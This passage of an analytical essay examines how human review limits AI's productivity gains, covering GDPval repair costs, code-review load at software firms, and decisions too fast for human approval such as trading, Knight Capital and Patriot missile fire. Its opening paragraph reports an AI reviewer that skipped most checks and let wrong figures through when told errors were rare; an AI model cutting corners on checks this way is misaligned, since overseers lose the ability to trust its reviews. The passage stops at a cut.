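Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs against company filings. When he told it that 3 percent of the briefs contained an error, although the true rate was 30 percent, it skipped about seven of the nine possible checks and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. When he told it the true rate, it let none through. The experiment used a single model with the costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people.

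Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much human review an AI system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy could end up paying for about a third more review.

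### What checking and repair did to AI's speed advantage

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how far review and repair can reduce a large gain in speed. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and the study compared AI deliverables with human ones. On the 220 publicly released tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, at a cost of $361. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the advantage as roughly a hundredfold, but noted that this figure left out the human work needed in practice.

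Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated what would happen if an expert reviewed each AI deliverable and redid the task from scratch when it wasn't good enough. Review took 109 minutes and cost $86. They counted a deliverable as good enough if graders preferred it to the human one, which happened 39 percent of the time for GPT-5. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, made up of 4.5 for the AI, 109 for the review and 246 for redoing the other 61 percent. An expert working without AI would take 1.12 times as long and cost 1.18 times as much. If the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts instead of redoing the task, those ratios rise to 1.39 and 1.63.

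| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Raw speed advantage | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

The raw speed advantage shrank from one model to the next, but the usable advantage grew. An expert would have lost time by trying GPT-4o. With GPT-5, most of the remaining time went to redoing work rather than reviewing it, and even free, instant review would have raised the one-attempt figure only to about 1.6.

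These estimates are probably too pessimistic about repair. When other experts rated deliverables that had lost to the human version, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29 percent of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", so many of the rejected deliverables needed little or no repair. Lijo recalculated the one-attempt figure without assuming a full redo and got a range from 1.12 to 3.56. The upper end applies if no deliverable needs repair. In that case review time sets the limit, and an instant AI would raise the figure only to 3.7 unless reviews got shorter.

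Other assumptions favor the AI. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error and starts as soon as the draft is ready, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The 109 minutes come from graders who were comparing deliverables, and a colleague deciding whether to send out a report might be faster or slower.

The newer *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also found a wide gap in speed between AI alone and experts using AI. Experts who used AI took 23 percent less time than experts without it, which made them 1.3 times as fast, although the interval, from −5 to 46 percent, includes zero. The AI system alone took 87 percent less time, which made it about 8 times as fast. The gap does not measure review time, because experts who use AI also write, prompt and make decisions.

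### The Yale trial of professionals using AI

A trial at Yale suggests that the term for errors that reviewers introduce could be large. Fuqua (2026), in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, summarises the result as stronger models producing better work until a human reviewer joins the process. The trial, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), supports a narrower conclusion.

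Merali recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform, and randomly assigned each person either no AI or one of 13 language models. They worked on tasks from their own professions, such as evaluating vendor contracts or analysing the results of a business experiment, and took about 26 minutes per task. They earned $15, plus another $15 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7. For the tasks that needed no outside tools, Merali also had the models answer alone and sent those answers to graders.

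The models' own answers improved by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best averaged above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had. Their AI-assisted work was better than what the weakest models produced alone, but worse than what the strongest models produced alone. But newer models saved them time, about 8 percent for each year of progress.

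The flat trend in human-assisted grades is uncertain. Merali estimated from 167 pieces of work that these grades changed by −0.03 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to +0.27, which rules out a gain as large as the models' own but not a gain half that size. Grades rose with the model's release date, but part of that rise reflects the benefit of having any AI, because the analysis included people without AI and assigned them the earliest date.

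The trial also had no review step. Participants did the task themselves with access to a chatbot, rather than approving a finished AI answer. Some may have asked the model for only part of the work, or described the task badly. Participants also had no financial reason to improve their work beyond a grade of 5, and they could earn more per hour by finishing sooner. The tasks were short and the chatbots had few tools, so the results may not apply to agents that work for hours. To measure the effect of review, a trial would have to give people finished drafts of known quality and let them approve, reject or edit each one.

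Merali's earlier trial with translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), had a different result. In it, 300 professionals completed 1,800 translation tasks, and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in model compute. People can therefore pass on at least some of a better model's quality. The results may differ because translators can compare a complete draft with the original line by line, whereas consultants have no such text to check a recommendation against.

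The risk that reviewers make good work worse depends on what they are allowed to do. A reviewer who can rewrite drafts can make even the best ones worse. If reviewers can only approve a draft or send it back with objections, they can do harm only by wrongly refusing it or by raising bad objections that the agent follows. An organisation that worries about the Yale result could therefore stop its reviewers from rewriting drafts and still require their approval.

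## How the load on human reviewers has grown

When reviewers are already busy, a small increase in their workload can cause a large increase in delay. Software offers good evidence of how busy they have become, because code-hosting sites record when a developer proposes a change, who comments on it and when somebody accepts it.

A developer, or an agent working for one, edits a separate copy of the shared code and opens a pull request. The author or an automatic tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines and comment on them. The author replies and revises until a reviewer accepts or rejects the change. Somebody then merges the accepted change into the main code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists several purposes of review besides catching defects, such as spreading knowledge of the code and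 sharing responsibility for it. The team may therefore lose some of these benefits when a reviewer approves a change without reading it, even if the code is fine.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. Its records from January 2024 to April 2026 cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

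The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. More people were also writing code, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If the average length grew in the same proportion, each reviewer had about 3.5 times as many lines to review.

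The company handled most of the extra volume with AI review bots:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can mean that the reviewer read the whole change and found no problems, or that they didn't read it at all.

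The amount of human review grew even though the share of pull requests that received it fell. If the "before" shares hold for early 2025, then of every 100 pull requests at that time, 39 received a written comment from a human reviewer and 11 received no human review. By April 2026, the company had 310 pull requests for every 100 it had in early 2025. Of those 310, about 65 received a comment and 99 received no human review, so the company had almost as many unreviewed pull requests as it had pull requests in total in early 2025.

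The company kept up with the rise in volume because a growing share of pull requests bypassed careful review, not because reviewers got faster. Before the rise, 90 percent of pull requests with a commented human review merged within about 63 hours of the first edit. This 90th-percentile time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed careful review. AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer from first human review to closing than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month.

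This company is the closest match so far to the prediction that organisations will drop human approval, although it did so for only about a third of its changes. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in public projects on GitHub. The company had a target for the number of merged pull requests, so waiting for a colleague to approve a change made the target harder to meet. Most public projects have no such target. The bots also reached all of the company's developers at about the time of the target, so their spread reflects a management decision as well as pressure from the review queue.

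The thinner review did not produce an obvious rise in defects. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. But a revert occurs only if somebody notices a problem soon and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Neither measure covers service outages, undiscovered security holes, or code that works but is hard to modify later. The company may also have used AI more for its safer changes. The results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they can't show that the missing reviews were worthless.

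AI may not account for the whole doubling. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months, they found an increase of about 50%. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers in early 2026, and the data can't separate AI's part in it from other causes. Spending on one tool, Claude Code, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or about $19 for each pull request by the end. At $60 an hour, that would pay for 19 minutes of a reviewer's time.

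### From lines of code to releases

Results from a single company with generous budgets and an ambitious target don't generalize well to the average developer. Demirer and colleagues, whose estimate of the elasticity between AI and human effort appeared earlier, used public GitHub activity and Microsoft's internal records for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and measured the difference between the two groups 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

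Their data cover AI autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and interactive agents, which edit files and run tests while the developer supervises. In the table, a commit is a set of related edits that a developer records together, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
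| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Developers with interactive agents changed more than eight times as many lines but shipped only a fifth more releases. Code review can't explain the whole difference, because most of it arises before a pull request is opened and any colleague is asked for approval. Agents may write longer code for the same result. The developer also has to decide what to build, read what the agent wrote and throw some of it away. This is human checking too, but a firm would still need most of it after abolishing its approval gates.

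Review is a more plausible explanation for the later drop, from 65 percent more pull requests to 20 percent more releases. But releases also depend on testing, coordination and habit. A team that releases once a month will still make twelve releases a year however much code it writes, although each release may contain more.

Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra AI output is a poor substitute for missing human effort. Suppose 1 percent more code and 1 percent more human work would each raise output at one stage of production by half a percent. Doubling the code without adding human work would then raise output by 21 percent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent, so the first doubling provides most of the possible gain. If code could replace human work perfectly, doubling it would raise output by 50 percent,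 and adding more code would keep raising output.

This estimate can't show that review is necessary, because the model assumes that an agent's output has no value until a person has reviewed it, except in the extreme case where AI needs no review. The model also holds human effort at the later stages fixed when AI speeds up the earlier ones, although according to the paper, developers would in practice shift their effort between stages.

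Another weakness of the comparison is that developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found 23 percent more commits after adoption. That is far less than the 109 percent for interactive agents, but larger than the effect on releases. The effect on releases also differed by product, at 29 percent for Claude Code and close to zero for the interactive agents from GitHub and OpenAI.

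They also counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since the middle of 2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch has not grown in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. In either case, faster approval would not have helped these developers much, since they were already releasing more than people wanted to use. These data are little guide to software that companies write for themselves or for other businesses, where a customer may be waiting for every change.

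### Slower review at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how firms moved their effort. They used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work through code changes, task lists and calendars. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, they could compare changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not. In the August version of the paper, which covered 718 firms, coding agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

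*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the figures from the November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. After a firm adopted agents, lines of code rose by 44 percent and pull requests by 35.7 percent. Finished tasks rose by 13.7 percent, a borderline statistically significant result. The time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1 percent. Changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and active review took 58.5 percent longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6 percent.

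Chen and Stratton estimate that the firms also shifted labour from coding to review, with coding labour falling by 22.7 percent and review labour rising by 43.4 percent. If the 58.5 percent increase in active review time per pull request had all been work, review labour would have more than doubled, because the number of pull requests also grew. The estimated increase in review labour is only about 6 percent per pull request. Most of the extra time was therefore probably spent waiting, for instance for the author to revise the code or the reviewer to return to it. Firms may be able to shorten such waits without reducing scrutiny.

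Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that teams with AI mostly rubber-stamp their reviews and ship more faults, but he withdrew both claims after reading the paper. He now takes the gap between 35.7 percent more pull requests and 13.7 percent more finished tasks as a sign that reviewers are catching bad work. He may be right, but the gap would also appear if developers began splitting each task into more pull requests, or if some of the new code served no task on the list. A count of bug reports also doesn't measure how serious the bugs were, and the paper has no data on outages. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

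Hiring more reviewers would help these firms only slowly. In 82.8 percent of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. A new employee can start writing code with an agent on the first day but may need months before they can usefully review an old payment system. In the queue model, a second reviewer doubles capacity at once, which is too optimistic for this work.

The paper is still a working paper, and its figures may change. Jellyfish described a preliminary version, covering 500 companies and 100,000 engineers, in which AI tools did not significantly increase the number of features shipped. Later versions include more data on agents, which have larger effects than the earlier coding assistants. The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures.

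The paper ends with a simulation of the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4 percent. Growth then averages about 35 percent a year instead of 10, and output in 2031 is almost three times as high as in the first scenario.

The gap between the two paths indicates how large the incentive behind the competition argument is, and Woodruff worries that managers will respond by weakening review. A firm can raise the limit below which changes need no approval, or have one model approve another's work, and its approval time will fall just as it would if review had really improved. But the 341.4 percent figure comes from faster review, and the simulation does not include a scenario in which firms stop reviewing. A firm that dropped review would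 gain speed but also release the defects its reviewers now catch. The projection also extends trends in AI coding over five years, a long time for tools that have changed so much in two.

### Why review thinned in one place and lengthened in another

The share of changes that received a human review with comments fell by almost half at the company that doubled its output, while reviews at the 655 firms became longer and drew more comments. Both results could be right, because volume grew by very different amounts in the two studies.

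Human review grew by similar amounts in both studies. At the single company, the number of reviewers rose by 50 percent, and the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by roughly two thirds. At the 655 firms, review labour rose by an estimated 43.4 percent and pull requests by 35.7 percent, so the extra labour was enough to maintain the time spent on each pull request. The single company had 210 percent more pull requests to cover. It would have needed about triple the reviewers to keep the same number per pull request, and neither study reports a firm that made an increase close to that.

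The studies also cover different sets of pull requests. The falling shares at the single company are based on all pull requests, including those nobody reviewed. Among the changes people reviewed carefully, waits stayed above their old level, and AI-authored changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones. Taken alone, those reviews would support Chen and Stratton's conclusion that review had become slower and more thorough.

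Review bots alone explain little, since 79.1 percent of the 655 firms had adopted AI review tools and people there still did most of the reviewing. The company differed by letting some changes through with automated review and no human review. It also had a numerical target and a deadline, which make a queue harder to tolerate.

The average firm among the 655 may instead be at an earlier stage of the same process, with queues still growing and managers moving staff to deal with them. At the single company, waits lengthened through 2025, and the average fell only afterwards, because changes were bypassing careful review. If volume at the 655 firms also triples, some will probably start to let changes through unreviewed. Later data could test this by checking whether the firms with the fastest growth in pull requests also have the largest falls in human review.

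### What reviewers report

Surveys measure workload less precisely than these records, but they help explain why agents' pull requests take effort to review. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Of those who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 71 percent said their reviews had shifted towards broader matters such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. A majority also spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

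AI contributes to this shift in two ways. It catches many small faults before a person looks at the change, which frees the reviewer to think about design. It also makes prototypes so easy to build that some authors no longer discuss the design with anyone first, so the reviewer is the first person to question it. Objecting to the design of a finished change is harder than objecting to a plan, and it wastes more work.

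Developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who did not. This correlation doesn't rule out that the tools save time, since overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to try them. About 9 percent of the people who received the survey answered it, and the result may differ among those who were too busy to reply.

Interviewees also complained of authors who submit code they have not properly read. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries about this problem. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes on principle, but they wanted a clear reason for the change, a limited scope, evidence that it worked, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these are missing, the reviewer has to work out what the author should have explained, extra work that the paper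 calls "reviewability debt". An author who saves an hour by skipping the explanation may add 20 minutes of work for each of four reviewers, so the team loses time overall even though the author's own output has risen. Review time therefore depends partly on what authors submit, and a project can change that with a rule about what a pull request must contain.

Volunteer projects have fewer ways to respond, since they cannot move paid staff from coding to review. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 open-source repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which the rate at which projects merged contributions from one-time contributors fell 18 percent below its expected level. Some of the rejected contributions were no doubt bad, but turning away strangers is also an easy way to protect reviewers' time, and projects that do so will refuse some capable newcomers.

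The extent of the problem is uncertain. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI tools. Fewer than half (45 percent) named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, even though the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an interest in that answer. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, so much of the review that takes place may catch less than it used to.

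### Books and stock images

AI output has also reached markets outside software. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), who found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. They also cite Goldberg and Lam (2026), who found a large increase in supply on a stock image marketplace, where newcomers displaced some established sellers.

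These studies count products rather than hours of review, so they don't measure how much extra work anyone did. They do show a load that wouldn't appear in an approval queue. A publishing house employs editors to turn down weak manuscripts, and if submissions tripled, its managers would see the backlog and the higher wage bill. When authors publish directly, readers have to sort through three times as many new books themselves, and nobody records the time they spend doing it.

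## Decisions that must be made faster than a person can answer

Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but not the time one person takes to notice a request, think about it and answer. Some decisions can't wait for approval because they lose their value, or the harm occurs, before a person can perceive the situation, judge it and respond. Whether approval is possible depends on the person's response time relative to this deadline, rather than relative to the machine's time as in Amdahl's law. A developer has time to approve most bug fixes whether the agent takes ten minutes or ten seconds, but a missile crew may have no time to approve an interception even if its computer is slow.

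Pressing a button when an expected light comes on takes about a fifth of a second and requires no judgement. Drivers usually take a second or more to brake for something unexpected. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on avoiding mid-air collisions allows 12.5 seconds: 0.1 to see an object, 1 to recognise it as an aircraft, 5 to realise that it is on a collision course, 4 to decide which way to turn, 0.4 to move the controls and 2 for the aircraft to respond. Because realising the danger and choosing what to do take nine of those seconds, a display that pointed out the collision course might save several seconds, far more than a quicker control would.

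These figures assume that the person is already paying attention. Somebody who has to come back from another task, or wake up, needs minutes.

| Decision | Time available | Can a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in a speed race | Thousandths of a second at most | No |
| Pulling a fighter aircraft out of a dive | The last second or two | No |
| Firing at an incoming missile | Seconds to a minute or so | Sometimes, with little checking |
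| Cutting a hacked computer off from the network | Under a minute to hours | Often, if somebody is on duty |

Few business decisions have deadlines like these. Most bank payments can wait for a second person. Even a short deadline is a reason to act automatically only if doing nothing is worse than the mistakes the machine will make. A trading firm that misses a trade loses a small profit, while a ship that fails to fire at a missile may sink. Governments have kept people in charge of nuclear launch, where the deadline is also short, partly because a mistaken launch would be much worse than a late one.

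### Automated trading

The shortest deadlines occur when a price changes in one market before traders elsewhere have updated their offers. If futures on an American share index rise in Chicago, someone may briefly still offer a related fund at the old price. Fast traders rush to buy it while the seller rushes to cancel the offer.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. They obtained all the messages between traders and the exchange for 350 stocks over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed attempts to trade or cancel that ordinary market data leave out. Stocks in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A person takes about 200,000 microseconds to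 press a button, so a firm that required human approval for each order would lose practically every race.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* understates the delay from human approval when it supposes that a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's latency. If the program needs 100 microseconds to decide and the person needs a fifth of a second to approve, the person accounts for 99.95 percent of the latency, and removing the approval makes the decision about 2,000 times faster.

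But this deadline exists partly because exchanges process orders one at a time in the order of arrival, so somebody has to come first even if several firms see the same news at the same moment. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange would collect orders for a short interval and execute them together, and a lead of a few microseconds would rarely matter. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17 percent. The average race is worth only about £2, but they put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year.

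Batch auctions would leave time for a person to approve every trade only if the intervals were many seconds long. But they do show that an exchange or a regulator can lengthen a deadline for everybody. A single firm that slowed down on its own would lose to the others. The competition argument therefore holds for firms under the present rules, but it doesn't establish that the rules must stay as they are.

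In the United States, automatic limits screen trading orders that people could not approve one by one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that brokers with direct access to the markets must have controls that systematically limit their financial exposure. These controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, or that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires thresholds for each customer and for the broker as a whole, with finer limits by sector or security where appropriate.

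Suppose a risk manager decides on Monday that a customer may have at most $5 million in outstanding orders. For the rest of the week, software checks every order against that limit before sending it. The manager can take as long as necessary to choose the limit, and each check takes almost no time.

A very high limit, however, amounts to approving everything in advance. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which summarizes examination findings by the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms that set limits at unreasonable levels for their business or could not document why the levels were reasonable. Others had inadequate procedures for changing limits during the day, including for approving changes beforehand and ensuring that temporary increases ended. A person has time to set and change limits properly, so the need for speed does not justify these failures.

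### What went wrong at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems sent millions of unwanted orders into the market over about 45 minutes, and the firm ultimately lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

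The system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its code still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on the system's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with this flag on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old feature. Power Peg was originally designed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the filled shares and never retested the feature. So the eighth server kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders turned into four million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second.

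Branwen finds the loss unsurprising because no high-frequency trading firm could put many people into its loops and stay profitable, so it is hard for people to work out what is wrong and intervene before the losses mount. Branwen is right that such firms can't put many people in the loop, since nobody can approve 1,500 trades a second. But a person who approved the 212 customer orders wouldn't have caught the fault either, because the orders were fine and the fault was in what the system did afterward.

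Forty-five minutes is also a long time, more than 200 times the 12.5 seconds that aviation guidance allows for avoiding a collision. Knight's staff also had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

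At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could stop orders. The monitoring screen lagged in heavy trading, raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

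Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning them. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted almost immediately. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so a person who disconnected the system after five minutes would have kept it near $50 million. These averages are rough because neither the positions nor the loss grew steadily, but even a fairly slow person with an off-switch could probably have prevented most of the damage.

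Knight lacked a working alarm, an automatic limit and a rule about when to disconnect. It also lacked a written procedure for double-checking the installation, which the SEC concluded could have averted the episode. Knight could have done this approval check at any time in the days before 1 August. None of these controls required a person to approve trades at the speed of the market. Knight was already familiar with automatic shutdowns, which it used for some strategies of one trading group.

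Branwen's reading is still partly right, because staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. But they didn't need to know the cause to disconnect the system. Disconnecting it would have interrupted about 1 percent of US share trading, including customers' legitimate orders, and few employees would want to make that choice on their own authority. So someone has to decide beforehand how large an unexplained position must be to justify disconnecting the system.

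The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for about a year by then, and Knight had concluded in its own assessment that it complied. In October 2011 another of its systems had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, under 3 percent of the 2012 trading loss, in its first enforcement action under the rule.

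### Missile defence

An off-switch helped little with the Patriot, an American air-defence system, because a single launch could do all the harm. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies them. In one mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator intervenes. This automatic mode exists because a short-range ballistic missile may leave a crew only seconds to react, and several missiles may arrive together.

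During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the system's performance in a 2005 report, and Britain's Ministry of Defence separately investigated the loss of its aircraft.

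That aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery received no identification signal from the Tornado and had no working link to the headquarters that could have told it what else was in the air. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

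A person was therefore in the loop, but the approval did not help. Once the computer had misclassified the aircraft as a missile, the crew had only as long to decide as they would have had for a real missile, and nearly everything they could consult in that minute came from the same system. More time to think would not have saved the Tornado, though a link to headquarters might have. The value of a quick approval depends on whether the person has information that the machine lacks.

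The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft its policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). A false missile track appeared on a crew's screens, and a commander ordered them to bring their launchers to the ready. He was preparing to fire but had not yet given the order. People thought the system would wait for it, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

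The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while nine ballistic missiles came in. With so many friendly aircraft passing the radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, and changes to software, displays and training to allow it.

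The deadline test supports using the automatic mode more narrowly. A ballistic missile may leave no time for approval, but many aircraft do, so a battery could fire automatically at ballistic missiles and wait for an operator's approval before firing at aircraft. This depends on the system telling the two apart, which it failed to do with the Tornado.

American policy draws a similar distinction. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Three senior officials must approve the design of most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve the weapons before the military fields them. The weapons must also stay within the time and area their operators intend,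 or else break off the attack or ask for further instructions.

The directive exempts some defensive systems from this senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases with people in them, or on crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. A saturation attack has more incoming weapons than the defenders can handle individually. The exemption applies only if an operator supervises the weapon and it is limited to selecting materiel targets, such as missiles or drones, not people. Exempt systems still go through the ordinary approvals for buying weapons.

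Human supervision is limited when the system is defending against a fast missile. An operator can stop the second launch if the first was a mistake, or switch the system off when friendly aircraft are about to pass, but probably can't recall an interceptor that takes seconds to reach its target. Most of the protection against mistaken launches has to come from choosing where and when to turn on the automatic mode.

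### The 2026 revision of Directive 3000.09

The directive dates from 2012, and the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it in a briefing for Congress. On 5 June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September. *Trump’s AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published that week, treated the update as still to come. The 2023 wording is therefore best read as text due for revision.

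Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked the secretary of defense how the Pentagon would reduce the risks to American and allied forces if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The Patriot crews faced these risks in 2003, when all the people their missiles killed were on their own side.

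Congress may write some of the requirements into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would require that human operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and stop an attack or take manual control, and it would make the directive's senior review a legal requirement. The House committee's version mostly instructs the Pentagon to consider these matters when it updates the directive, and Liang says it is uncertain whether the Senate text will reach final passage.

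Part of the dispute is about which systems the directive covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that chooses targets and assigns drones to them should count as an autonomous weapon even if it doesn't fly the drones. This matters for approval because a person could authorise each drone's attack after the software had already decided the targets and their order. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already run fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of policy. The military could remove approval for those weapons by changing a setting.

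CSIS also describes pressure toward autonomy that has little to do with reaction time. Most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, and an enemy who jams that link prevents human approval, however much time is available. A single strike by a small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone and a commander who decides whether to attack. A military might automate such strikes to get round jamming or to save staff. Neither reason requires a decision faster than a person can make it, so the case for exempting missile defences does not apply to these strikes.

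### Avoiding the ground in a fighter aircraft

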